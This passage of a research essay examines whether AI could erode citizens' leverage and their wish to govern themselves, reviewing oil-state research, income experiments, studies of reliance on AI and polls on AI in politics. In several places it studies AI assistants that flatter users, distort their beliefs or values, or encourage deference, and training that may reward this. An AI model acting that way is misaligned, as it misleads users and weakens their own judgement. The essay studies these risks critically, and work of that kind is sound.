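Kulveit and his colleagues also worry that AI could produce entertainment so compelling that people become passive consumers. They point out that culture shapes what people value, and that many past societies would have found the modern Western attachment to individual freedom wrong or hard to understand. Machines that make most of a society's culture could therefore change how much its members care about freedom. This could happen whether or not anyone still needed their labour, so it isn't evidence that being needed sustains people's desire for a say in government.

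David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, expects a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, with no work required) to make people more political. He told 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that many people living on it would end up as "full-time activists", because they would have plenty of time and their only way to get richer would be to persuade the government to give their group more. Duvenaud thinks this would make politics so unstable that governments would look for ways to take power away from citizens.

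### Why people might not let it happen

If people still want a say, they will presumably fight to keep it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing how each loss of influence leads to another but not how people might notice, organise and push back. Jedlička expects serious conflict to begin before the most advanced AI arrives, because people act on what they think is coming. Depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers who expect AI to make them powerless might act while they can still strike.

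Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, raises other objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Even if nobody earned a wage, some people would still own the machines and receive the income from them, and governments could tax any income that went to AI systems. A few people would probably become very powerful, rather than everyone becoming powerless. This is a good objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which predicts that everyone will lose control. But it makes the paper's argument more relevant to entrenched power, because power can only be entrenched if someone holds it.

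Taxing AI and sharing the proceeds could keep everyone comfortable, but *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them. People who lose their savings today can usually earn more, but they couldn't if they had no jobs to go back to.

Davidson also thinks people could deal with the problem as it appears. A coup may be over before anyone can respond, but gradual change gives people time to understand what is happening and get help from AI. Duvenaud agrees that good AI advice is the main reason for hope, but thinks it might not be enough, because people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they did before the First World War. Governments also might not let citizens have AI systems that would help them organise against the government.

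Some critics question whether losing influence would be bad. Davidson argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that handing decisions to AI systems that reliably serve human interests could turn out very well. Matthew Barnett, commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment*, noted that the Industrial Revolution peacefully reduced the power of the aristocracy, and that hardly anyone regrets it. But the aristocracy lost power to other people, many of whom gained a vote, and nobody would gain one if ordinary citizens lost power to a government and its machines.

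After making these objections, Davidson tried to build the most convincing version of the argument. In this version, fierce competition rewards anyone who hands more control to AI, and people adopt beliefs that justify doing so. They stop caring about what will happen in twenty years, and most prefer AI systems that play down the danger to ones that tell them the truth. Davidson found this version more convincing than expected. It relies on a change in what people want, because without that change, a gradual loss of leverage gives people a reason to resist and some time to do it.

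### Oil states and the intelligence curse

Some governments can already get by without taxing their people much, because they live mostly on income from a resource such as oil. Political scientists call them *rentier states*. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could put every government in this position. A state or company that earned its money from AI would get little return from investing in people, so it would have little reason to look after them.

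*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI use now, before governments lose their reason to do so. It lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries that live on oil while most of their people are in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, which is rich and spends heavily on its citizens. Saudi Arabia is the more useful example here because, despite that spending, its citizens have very little say in how they are governed.

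The political scientist Michael Ross carried out the best-known test of whether oil keeps countries undemocratic. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those exporting more oil tended to be less democratic, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Ross tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each:

- **Rentier effect:** the government keeps taxes low and hands out benefits, which dampens pressure for democracy.
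- **Repression effect:** the government spends oil money on its security forces.
- **Modernisation effect:** the country gets rich without the social and cultural changes, such as better education, that usually help bring about democracy.

Repression reduces citizens' leverage, while the modernisation effect has more to do with their motivation, because people may never acquire the habits and expectations that lead them to demand a vote. The rentier effect could involve either. For example, a government that buys off the people most likely to organise a protest reduces citizens' leverage, because everyone else is as dissatisfied as before but has no leaders.

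Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the link itself in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil-rich countries might be undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. Saudi Arabia, for instance, was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors found oil there. Haber and Menaldo therefore tracked each country over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no systematic tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income grew.

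Andersen and Ross replied that the comparison combined two very different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments took over the industry and began to receive the money. When Andersen and Ross looked separately at the years after this change, they found that oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies, even in Haber and Menaldo's data. Ross (2013) reviewed the wider research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

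The later evidence seems to favour Ross, but it supports a narrower claim than the one people usually make about AI. Oil appears to help existing dictatorships survive. That doesn't mean it would turn an established democracy into a dictatorship, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. The change in the 1970s also suggests that it matters who receives the money. If AI profits stayed with private companies, governments would still need to raise revenue, and the companies might be the ones that no longer needed the public.

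A dictatorship can last even when its people want a say in how they are governed. In 2011, Bahrain's oil monarchy put down mass protests with the help of troops from Saudi Arabia. The protesters were clearly motivated but lacked the power to win.

### Whether taxpayers demand more

Comparisons between countries can't easily show what citizens are thinking, so some researchers have tested the link between taxes and motivation directly. If people look after their own money more carefully than money from elsewhere, they should try harder to control a government that taxes them.

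Laura Paler found some support for this in *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), an experiment with 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district that expected income from oil. She randomly assigned people to a campaign that led them to think of the district's budget as coming from either their taxes or a windfall. Those who thought about taxes were more willing to monitor the budget and take political action against the incumbent. Telling people how the district spent its money narrowed the difference between the groups, so those who thought about a windfall may have paid less attention to the budget without caring less about it.

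In Uganda, Lucy Martin used a game in which one player, the leader, divided a pot of money, and another, the citizen, could pay to punish a leader who kept too much. Sometimes the pot came from outside, and sometimes the citizen received money and then paid part of it into the pot as a tax. Citizens who had paid the tax were more willing to punish greedy leaders. Martin's explanation is that people mind losing what they have more than missing out on what they never had.

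Brandon de la Cuesta, Martin and two colleagues then found much weaker results in *Foreign Aid, Oil Revenues, and Political Accountability* (2021), which reported six experiments with citizens and members of parliament in Ghana and Uganda. Both groups showed little sign of treating money from oil or foreign aid differently from taxes. In related work, the same researchers argued that what matters is whether people feel the money belongs to them, which they can feel about oil and aid too.

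Together, these experiments give only modest support to the idea that untaxed people will demand less. They also suggest that the effect depends on how people think about the money. People who see a payment as a gift from the government may not become curious about the budget. If they believe they jointly own the source of the money, and can see how much the government keeps, they might watch that money as closely as they would their taxes.

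But all three studies took place in countries where people still worked and the government still needed them. A citizen in Martin's game could always punish the leader. Nobody has tested how long people would keep demanding things from a leader they couldn't punish.

### Whether money makes people quieter

Constant worried that comfort would make people neglect politics. If he was right, people who receive a secure income should follow politics less closely, even if they could still influence it.

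In the largest recent test, a non-profit in the United States gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. David Broockman and his colleagues (2024), in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, found no effect on whether people voted or how engaged they were in politics. Their political preferences hardly changed either.

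Broockman and his colleagues were mainly testing the opposite idea, that money makes people more politically active. Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones, perhaps because they have more time and fewer worries. If that were the main reason, an extra $12,000 a year should have raised turnout noticeably. The study was large enough to rule out an effect as big as the usual turnout gap between richer and poorer Americans would suggest. The result also counts against Constant, because the money didn't make people less active.

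The study is a limited test of a future in which AI pays for everything. Recipients had low incomes, and people on low incomes already take less part in politics, so their participation had less room to fall. Recipients also knew the payments would end after three years, and $12,000 a year isn't enough for most people to stop working. As OpenResearch's *Key Findings* points out, the money didn't come from the government, so recipients had no reason to feel grateful to politicians or to lobby them for more.

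Casino payments to the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, avoid some of these problems. The tribe opened a casino in the 1990s and began sharing part of the profits among its members, whether or not they worked, with no planned end to the payments. *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) followed both parents and children. The payments did not affect whether parents voted, but children from families that had been poor before the payments began were more likely to vote as adults.

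Some of the children became more politically active, perhaps because their families' circumstances improved at an important age. This is surprising because studies of turnout and television suggest that habits formed early in life matter most, so one might expect a generation raised on free money to lose interest first. But the study of the payments measured voting in US elections, and the tribe was the one paying, so it can't show whether the money made people less likely to challenge the tribe's own leaders.

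Neither study took away people's work, which may matter more than the money. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose one large factory had closed. The villagers had almost unlimited free time, but they borrowed fewer library books, read newspapers less and dropped out of political organisations. One would expect this if being needed helped keep people interested in politics. But the villagers had also become very poor and lost hope that the factory would reopen, and either could explain the change.

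Pensioners are a useful comparison because they have a secure income and rulers don't need their labour. American pensioners became more politically active as Social Security grew. They may feel that decades of work have earned them the right to complain, and people who had never had a job might not feel the same. Even so, the pensioners' example makes it hard to argue that people lose interest in politics simply because nobody needs them to work.

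### What payments without work would change

The evidence suggests that a guaranteed income would do little by itself to reduce adults' desire for a say in government. It might increase that desire, as Duvenaud predicts, because people would have more time and more at stake. The effect of losing work is harder to judge, because no study has followed working-age people who had a good income for life and no prospect of a job. But if the government needed neither their taxes nor their labour, citizens could want a say as much as ever and have little to bargain with except their votes.

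Payments could still change what people want a say about. Someone whose whole income comes from the government has a strong reason to care about the size of the payment and less reason to care who controls the police or appoints judges. A government could respond to every protest by raising the payment. Citizens would have good reason to think that political action worked, but they would only be practising how to demand more money. The people in Hadshar's scenario who vote for the best handouts are an extreme version of this.

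Losing leverage might also indirectly weaken citizens' desire for a say. People who protest and get nothing may give up, as Leon did, and later come to value a say less because its loss looks final. They would then lose the desire after they had lost the power, perhaps years later.

That delay gives people a chance to act. While AI still does only part of the work, citizens can strike, withhold cooperation and vote out governments that depend on them, and most of them still want a say. They could use that leverage to secure rights that don't depend on their being needed, such as public control over the revenue from AI or a vote on how the government shares it out. Such a vote would also give people some practice in governing. Constant thought institutions should give citizens "both the desire and the right" to take part in public affairs.

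## Whether relying on AI weakens the will to judge for oneself

A vote on AI revenue would give citizens practice in governing only if they did some of the thinking. Ines, whose assistant already fills in her draft ballot, could have it decide this vote too. After ten years of this, she might be unable to work out how to vote on a ballot measure without help. She might still be able to, but lose patience after reading a page. Or she might no longer care whether the choice was hers.

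People can lose skill, persistence or the wish to decide without losing the other two. Premise 3 is that AI reduces people's practice in governing themselves, but this threatens self-governance in the way Tocqueville feared only if people also lose the wish to decide. Most experiments so far have measured skill or persistence.

### Skill

The evidence is clearest for skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. Calculators and search engines had saved time without reducing learning. The paper's explanation is that students use a calculator for one step, such as a long division, and still work through the rest of the problem themselves, whereas they can give a chatbot the whole problem and accept its answer with little checking. The researchers Shaw and Nave call this kind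 of acceptance *cognitive surrender*.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shaw and Nave tested 1,372 people on puzzles designed so that the intuitive answer is usually wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers varied. Good advice raised their scores, and bad advice lowered them below the scores of people with no AI. Consulting the AI also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer.

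AI advice also makes people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect in experiments even though the model got almost every question wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate. For citizens, this may matter more than a few wrong answers, because a voter who knows she is unsure about a ballot measure might ask a neighbour or go to a meeting. But the experiments measured people while they had the advice in front of them, so they can't show whether anyone permanently lost an ability.

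### Persistence

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested what people would do after AI was taken away. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans, and each experiment lasted about 15 minutes.

In the first, participants worked through 15 increasingly hard fraction problems. For the first 12, some had an AI assistant in a sidebar that already had each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem. Their pay didn't depend on their answers and there was no penalty for a wrong one, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

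The second experiment repeated this with some corrections, and the third used reading-comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admissions test. Participants there answered five questions with or without AI, then three alone. These are the results for the final three problems in each experiment:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: controls | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: controls |
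|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, they instead based exclusions on a short test that everybody took beforehand without AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The gap in skipping shrank from 9 points to 3, and the remaining gap could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

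The evidence that AI hurts unaided performance is fairly good, but the evidence that it makes people give up is weaker. The reading experiment found a significant difference in skipping, but the 85 people in the AI group skipped only about 20 of their 255 questions (8%), against two or three skipped among the controls. Any answer given in under five seconds also counted as a skip.

How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mostly used it to get answers. They later skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 5% among people who had asked for hints and 7% among the controls. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have been more likely to give up anyway. The groups had similar results on the earlier test, but its three easy problems would hardly reveal who gives up on hard ones.

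Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI might reduce persistence. People get used to tasks taking seconds, so doing one unaided feels like more work than it used to. They also get fewer chances to find out what they can do on their own. Either could affect a citizen who has grown used to ten-second summaries and then has to read a 40-page planning application. But the researchers tested people immediately after they used AI, and the effect may have faded by the next morning.

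The experiments also provide little evidence about who people think should decide. Skipping a fraction problem has no consequences for the participant or anyone else, and a person who is tired of fractions can still want to choose the mayor. Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they present them as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment.

### Motivation

Evidence about motivation bears more directly on this question. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) asked 470 Americans to write at least 100 words about their past year. Half then wrote three personal goals for the coming months. The other half received three goals that a language model had derived from their writing, and had to retype them word for word.

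The AI's goals were more specific and easier to measure, and human raters agreed that they were better formed. But people felt less committed to them, rating their commitment at 4.53 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.05 among people who had written their own goals. They also felt less ownership, at 4.19 compared with 6.22. Two weeks later, 47% of those who returned had acted on at least two of the AI's goals, while 73% of the other group had acted on at least two of their own. The loss of ownership was largest among people with little confidence in their own abilities, who may also be the most likely to ask for help.

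A campaign might run into the same problem. An AI agent could turn a resident's complaint about buses into an excellent petition that she never shows her neighbours. In practice, though, she would probably edit the draft. Chi and colleagues didn't allow editing, and having to retype an AI's description of their own goals would put most people off.

This experiment can also be read more hopefully. The participants' marked lack of enthusiasm for the AI's goals suggests that they still wanted to set their own, because people who had lost the wish to decide wouldn't mind who had written their goals.

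Other studies have found a similar loss of motivation in work that people normally care about. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), people reported less intrinsic motivation (the desire to do something for its own sake) for creative work done with AI than for work done alone (4.08 compared with 4.93). Motivation from outside rewards fell less than half as much. Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin and Nan Jia had 269 people do writing tasks from their own occupations. According to beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*, those who copied the AI's text lost confidence in doing the work unaided and found it less meaningful.

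Plenty of evidence suggests the opposite. In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), 65% of the humanities and social science students surveyed said that AI had made them more motivated to learn, and 13% said it had made them less motivated. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments that also found gains in students' motivation. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, who consistently felt that AI had made them more able to act. Four of the nine researchers work at Google, and people who felt diminished by chatbots may not have become daily users, but neither is a reason to dismiss what these users reported.

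Both sets of findings could be right, because they mostly concern different moments. People who say that AI motivates them usually still have access to it. Lee, Yin and Jia found that copying from AI made work more enjoyable at first, but that the benefit reversed when participants went back to working by hand. If politics is similar, citizens with good assistants might enjoy public questions more than they do now, but find them duller than they do now whenever they had to work without the assistants.

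People can also come to rely more on AI without liking it more. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year and found that their self-rated dependence rose while both their positive and negative feelings about AI faded. The rise was small, from 6.0 to 6.9 on a scale from 5 to 20.

Some people recover the will to judge for themselves. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who had let AI take over a project until they no longer judged what it was doing and felt disconnected from the work. Relaxed deadlines and some teaching on how to work with AI helped some of them take charge again. This is only weak evidence against premise 4, that the loss doesn't correct itself, because these students had teachers who noticed the problem.

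### What people ask Claude to decide

Experimenters decide when their participants get AI and what for. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined what people hand over to AI when nobody is directing them. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

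They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that aren't truly their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes. They illustrate the outcomes with someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest:

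- **Reality distortion:** the AI leaves her believing that the forest is degraded scrubland.
- **Value judgement distortion:** she lets the AI settle what matters, and comes to accept that economic needs outweigh the forest when that isn't her own view.
- **Action distortion:** she is short of time and has the AI write her public comment, which doesn't express her position.

Another Claude model rated each conversation on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, though that is a fairly loose standard with only four levels.

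Severe cases were rare. In its own account of the study, Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software.

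Claude seldom pushed people. They asked it whether they were in the wrong, what to do and what to write, and usually accepted the answer. Some went much further, calling Claude "Master" or asking its permission for everyday decisions. Anthropic describes most of this as people "voluntarily ceding" their agency while Claude obliges.

The problem may be growing. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. A shift toward more personal subjects doesn't fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or only the mix of rated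 conversations may have changed, because as models improved, people had fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about and other kinds of conversation made up more of the ratings.

### Why users rate these conversations highly

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this may reveal a flaw in short-term feedback, because people rate an answer before they experience its consequences, or that it may reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

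One result gives the first reading only weak support. When users had apparently acted on Claude's words against their own values, for instance by sending a message it had drafted, their ratings were below average. But the researchers identified many of these cases by looking for expressions of regret, which made low ratings almost certain. Users who had acted on false beliefs mostly showed no regret and still rated the conversations highly. Choosing between the readings would require asking a random sample of users, months later, whether they were glad they had deferred.

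Neither reading shows that AI weakened people's wish to decide for themselves. If the feedback is flawed, people still want to use their own judgement and would be unhappy to see how little they had used it. If people have a robust desire to defer, they presumably had it before Claude existed and relied on priests, parents and horoscopes for guidance.

Sharma and colleagues also distinguish deference from disempowerment. Children defer to their parents and patients to their doctors, which does no harm unless it leads them to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions they don't endorse. Losing a skill is likewise harmless unless it has these effects. For example, people who use GPS aren't disempowered by being unable to navigate by the stars.

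That standard is sensible for personal advice, but self-governance also requires citizens to stay interested in politics and able to judge for themselves. If Ines's assistant votes exactly as she would have, she isn't disempowered on this definition, even if she never thinks about politics again and couldn't go back to deciding for herself. A whole country could therefore lose interest in governing itself without these figures showing it.

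### How training on approval could reward deference

AI companies have long trained assistants partly on what people like. People compare or rate answers, and the company trains a *preference model* to predict which answer they would prefer. The company then trains the assistant to produce answers that this model scores highly.

Suppose a voter asks how to vote on a school bond. One answer tells her to vote No, and another sets out both sides and asks what matters to her. If 55 raters in 100 prefer the answer that tells her how to vote, a preference model trained on their choices gives it a slightly higher score. An assistant trained hard on that score alone would tell people how to vote almost every time, including the 45 in 100 who would rather have thought it through. Nobody at the company would have chosen this, and the company's data would show that most users were pleased.

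Sharma and colleagues tested part of this mechanism. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the best using a preference model from training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless. Selecting more strongly for high-scoring answers barely changed how common disempowering answers were. So this preference model didn't reward deference as much as users' raw ratings would suggest, but it didn't discourage it either. Companies also train models on written principles and other material, which could make disempowering answers more or less common.

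Competition could have the same effect without any such training. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabelled assistants, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed, mostly because it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A company that offered only the challenging assistant would probably lose customers.

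An agreeable assistant differs somewhat from one that takes over decisions, and it might even make people surer of their own opinions. But it gives them less reason to test those opinions on other people, and arguing with other citizens is a large part of what Mill meant by practice.

### Whether use changes whom people turn to

Two sets of randomised experiments have tested whether using AI makes people want to use it more. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people took part for three weeks, and most of them discussed personal problems with an AI. Those given an agreeable assistant became nearly as inclined to take such problems to it as to friends and family. The gap between the two inclinations was 0.37 points narrower, on a seven-point scale, than among people given a neutral assistant. People with the agreeable assistant were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions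 with others, though they spent no less time with other people.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After five minutes, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The difference appeared regardless of which they had originally wanted. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people were meant to talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations turned personal.

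This is the closest anyone has come to showing experimentally that AI use changes whom people prefer to rely on, and it took only five minutes. But people who had wanted an AI also became more willing to choose a person after talking to one. A preference that shifts this quickly may not be hard to change back. People who take a family quarrel to a chatbot instead of a friend may also still make up their own minds about it.

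### The experiment that is missing

Nobody has yet followed citizens for years to see whether relying on AI for public questions makes them care less about having a say. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people about hypothetical everyday tasks. It calls for long-term studies of whether people keep the limits they set on AI's authority after delegation has gone well. A political version would need to track real decisions over a long period.

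Researchers could test this in a town where residents regularly vote on how to spend a public grant. They would randomly assign each volunteer one of two assistants for at least four years. One would recommend how to vote on every question and offer to cast the vote. The other would explain the question, ask users for their own view before commenting, and leave the voting to them. Comparing two assistants is more practical than comparing AI with no AI, because few people would give up AI for four years. Many of the volunteers should be under 21, since political habits seem to form early.

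Each year the researchers would measure the three possible losses separately:

- **Skill:** volunteers explain an unfamiliar proposal without help.
- **Persistence:** they work through a long, dull public document with a skip button on every page.
- **Wish to decide:** they say how much money they would need to let the assistant cast their vote on part of the grant, and some of these offers are real.

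The last measure adapts the laboratory method of Bartling, Fehr and Herz. It has to use a grant because paying people to give up their vote in an election is illegal. If the council really was considering ending the votes, the researchers could also announce this and count the people who objected. That would identify people like Marta, who seldom vote but might defend their right to.

In the last year the two groups would swap assistants. If people who had stopped caring about their vote started to care again, the loss would be reversible, at least after four years.

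Such a study would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 45% in the share of people who refuse to sell their vote, it would need about 1,560 people in each group at the end. Chi and colleagues lost 29% of their participants in two weeks. If half dropped out over four years, the study would have to start with more than 6,000 people. If half of those who remained used their own assistant instead of the assigned one, the measured effect would halve, and the study would need four times as many people, or about 25,000. Researchers could identify these participants from usage records, with their permission, and Anthropic has already let three outside institutions run their own studies on Claude data. The assistants would also be badly out of date by the end of the study.

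Even a smaller version would be informative if it kept the three measures separate. If people with the recommending assistant became worse at reading proposals but still demanded just as much for their vote, schools and better-designed assistants could deal with most of the damage. If the price they demanded fell year after year, and fastest among the youngest, that would be the first direct evidence that relying on AI weakens the desire for self-governance.

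## Whether people want AI to take part in politics, or to govern, in their place

Pollsters have asked people what they would like AI to do in politics, and a few researchers have let people try it. If most people would gladly let AI decide for them, it could reduce their participation as quickly as governments could adopt it, but if they mainly want help, the effect depends a lot on what is left for them to do.

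### From informing to deciding

AI could take part in politics in at least five ways, which take over progressively more of a citizen's work.

An AI system that *informs* people explains a ballot measure or a budget and leaves the rest to them. This makes it easier to take part in politics, but someone who reads only the AI's explanation may never hear from a neighbour who disagrees.

An AI that *mediates* collects a group's views and drafts a statement that most members could accept. Citizens' assemblies usually have only 50 to 200 members, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, and human facilitators can't read and summarise what tens of thousands of people write. An AI can, but people may then talk to it instead of to one another.

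An AI *delegate* speaks for one citizen who isn't there. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) point out in *Habermolt* that this lets people influence decisions in which they would otherwise have no say. However, people who send a delegate miss the discussion.

A system that *simulates* citizens predicts what they would say from data about them or people like them. Low and colleagues distinguish this from delegation, where people can inspect and change what the delegate says in their name. People who are simulated usually can't do this, and may not know about the simulation. A council could use simulated residents to improve a proposal before consulting the real ones, or to avoid consulting them.

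Finally, AI could *decide*. The budget service in the imagined city comes close, since the council nearly always passes the service's draft. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (September 2025) reported that Albania's government had appointed a chatbot called Diella as a minister.

Residents who can easily overrule an AI that makes decisions may have more control than residents who do whatever an AI adviser suggests.

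The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI, asked about four of these roles in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, an online survey in which participants also respond to one another's ideas. The round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries.

| Role | What participants chose or accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | AI helps them understand the issues, and they decide | 49.7% |
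| Mediating | AI looks for common ground whenever that might be useful | 38.0% |
| Mediating | The common ground that AI finds becomes the basis for new rules | 13.5% |
| Speaking for them | AI represents their arguments | 26.6% |
| Speaking for them | AI attends a meeting in their place | 9.5% |
| Deciding | AI decides on their behalf | 3.7% |

The first and last rows are answers to one question, about how people would most like their community to make decisions. The other rows come from separate questions, so small differences between rows mean little. But far more people wanted AI to help them than wanted it to replace them. Few wanted another person to decide for them either (8.4%).

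The project recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 67% of the participants were under 35. It doesn't present the results as a representative poll. The project promotes the use of AI in democracy, and calls the choices it prefers "empowerment" and the others "surrender".

### Thinking that AI would decide better

In the same round, 36.6% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, about the same share as in 2025. But AI was the first choice of decision-maker for only 3.7%, so at least about nine in ten of those who agreed preferred some other arrangement.

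People can consistently hold both views. Someone may think a financial adviser would manage their savings better than they do and still refuse to hand over the account. Also, the comparison here was with politicians, and many people expect little of them.

The project also asked participants to suppose that AI made more accurate decisions than humans. Even then, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with one explanation, that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected. For these people, good results evidently aren't the only reason to want a say, so a competent AI wouldn't remove their desire for one. But they were judging a hypothetical AI, and might answer differently after a real one had written good budgets for ten years.

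### Two versions of the 58%

A more famous figure from the Global Dialogues has been reported in two ways. *How the World Lives with AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's report for 2025, states that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* instead gives two separate shares from the fourth round, which had 1,052 participants. In that round, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials to do so.

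The second version is almost certainly right. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, the question was how far people trusted chatbots to act in their best interests, and it did not mention representatives. Two of the project's other figures for trust in chatbots alone are also close to 58%: 55% in the 2025 report and 56.6% from Agnew, the project's research director. A figure that pools three rounds, in *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, is lower, at 50%.

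The wording matters. If 58% of people trust their chatbot and 28% trust their representatives, the share who trust only the chatbot could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who trusts representatives also trusts the chatbot, to 58%, if nobody trusts both.

Neither version shows that people want chatbots to govern. Participants trusted family doctors even more than chatbots, but that doesn't mean they want doctors to run the country.

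### The 41% who would hand over policy

The polling company Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank that sponsored the poll, surveyed 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39 between 31 October and 2 November 2025. They asked about a proposal to take power away from most human lawmakers and give an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* shows that 41% supported the proposal, including 21% who strongly supported it. Another 49% opposed it, including 35% who strongly opposed it, and 10% weren't sure.

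The same poll found that 36% would let AI determine people's rights, including rights to speech, religion and property. 35% agreed with putting AI in control of the world's largest militaries, with the stated aim of reducing deaths from war. The wording of that question gave people a good reason to agree without mentioning any reason to object.

A larger survey points the other way. Researchers led by a team at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 American adults of all ages between 5 July and 1 August 2026. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision about who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or quicker medical treatment. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% didn't want AI involved at all, while 34% would let it assist with hiring and 26% with parole.

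The share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in the Rutgers survey, and 27% used one every day. Over the same period, the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Sorota predicted anger from people who feel that algorithms ignore them, but the survey question didn't establish why people were angry, and the reason could as easily be AI's effect on their jobs or electricity bills.

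Results from other countries look more like the Rutgers survey than the Rasmussen poll. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* describes surveys in Britain and Japan in which people were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly opposed letting it make democratic decisions. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* reports that most people in an OECD survey were sceptical that their governments would use AI well, for example by keeping final authority with humans in critical areas.

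### Why the polls disagree

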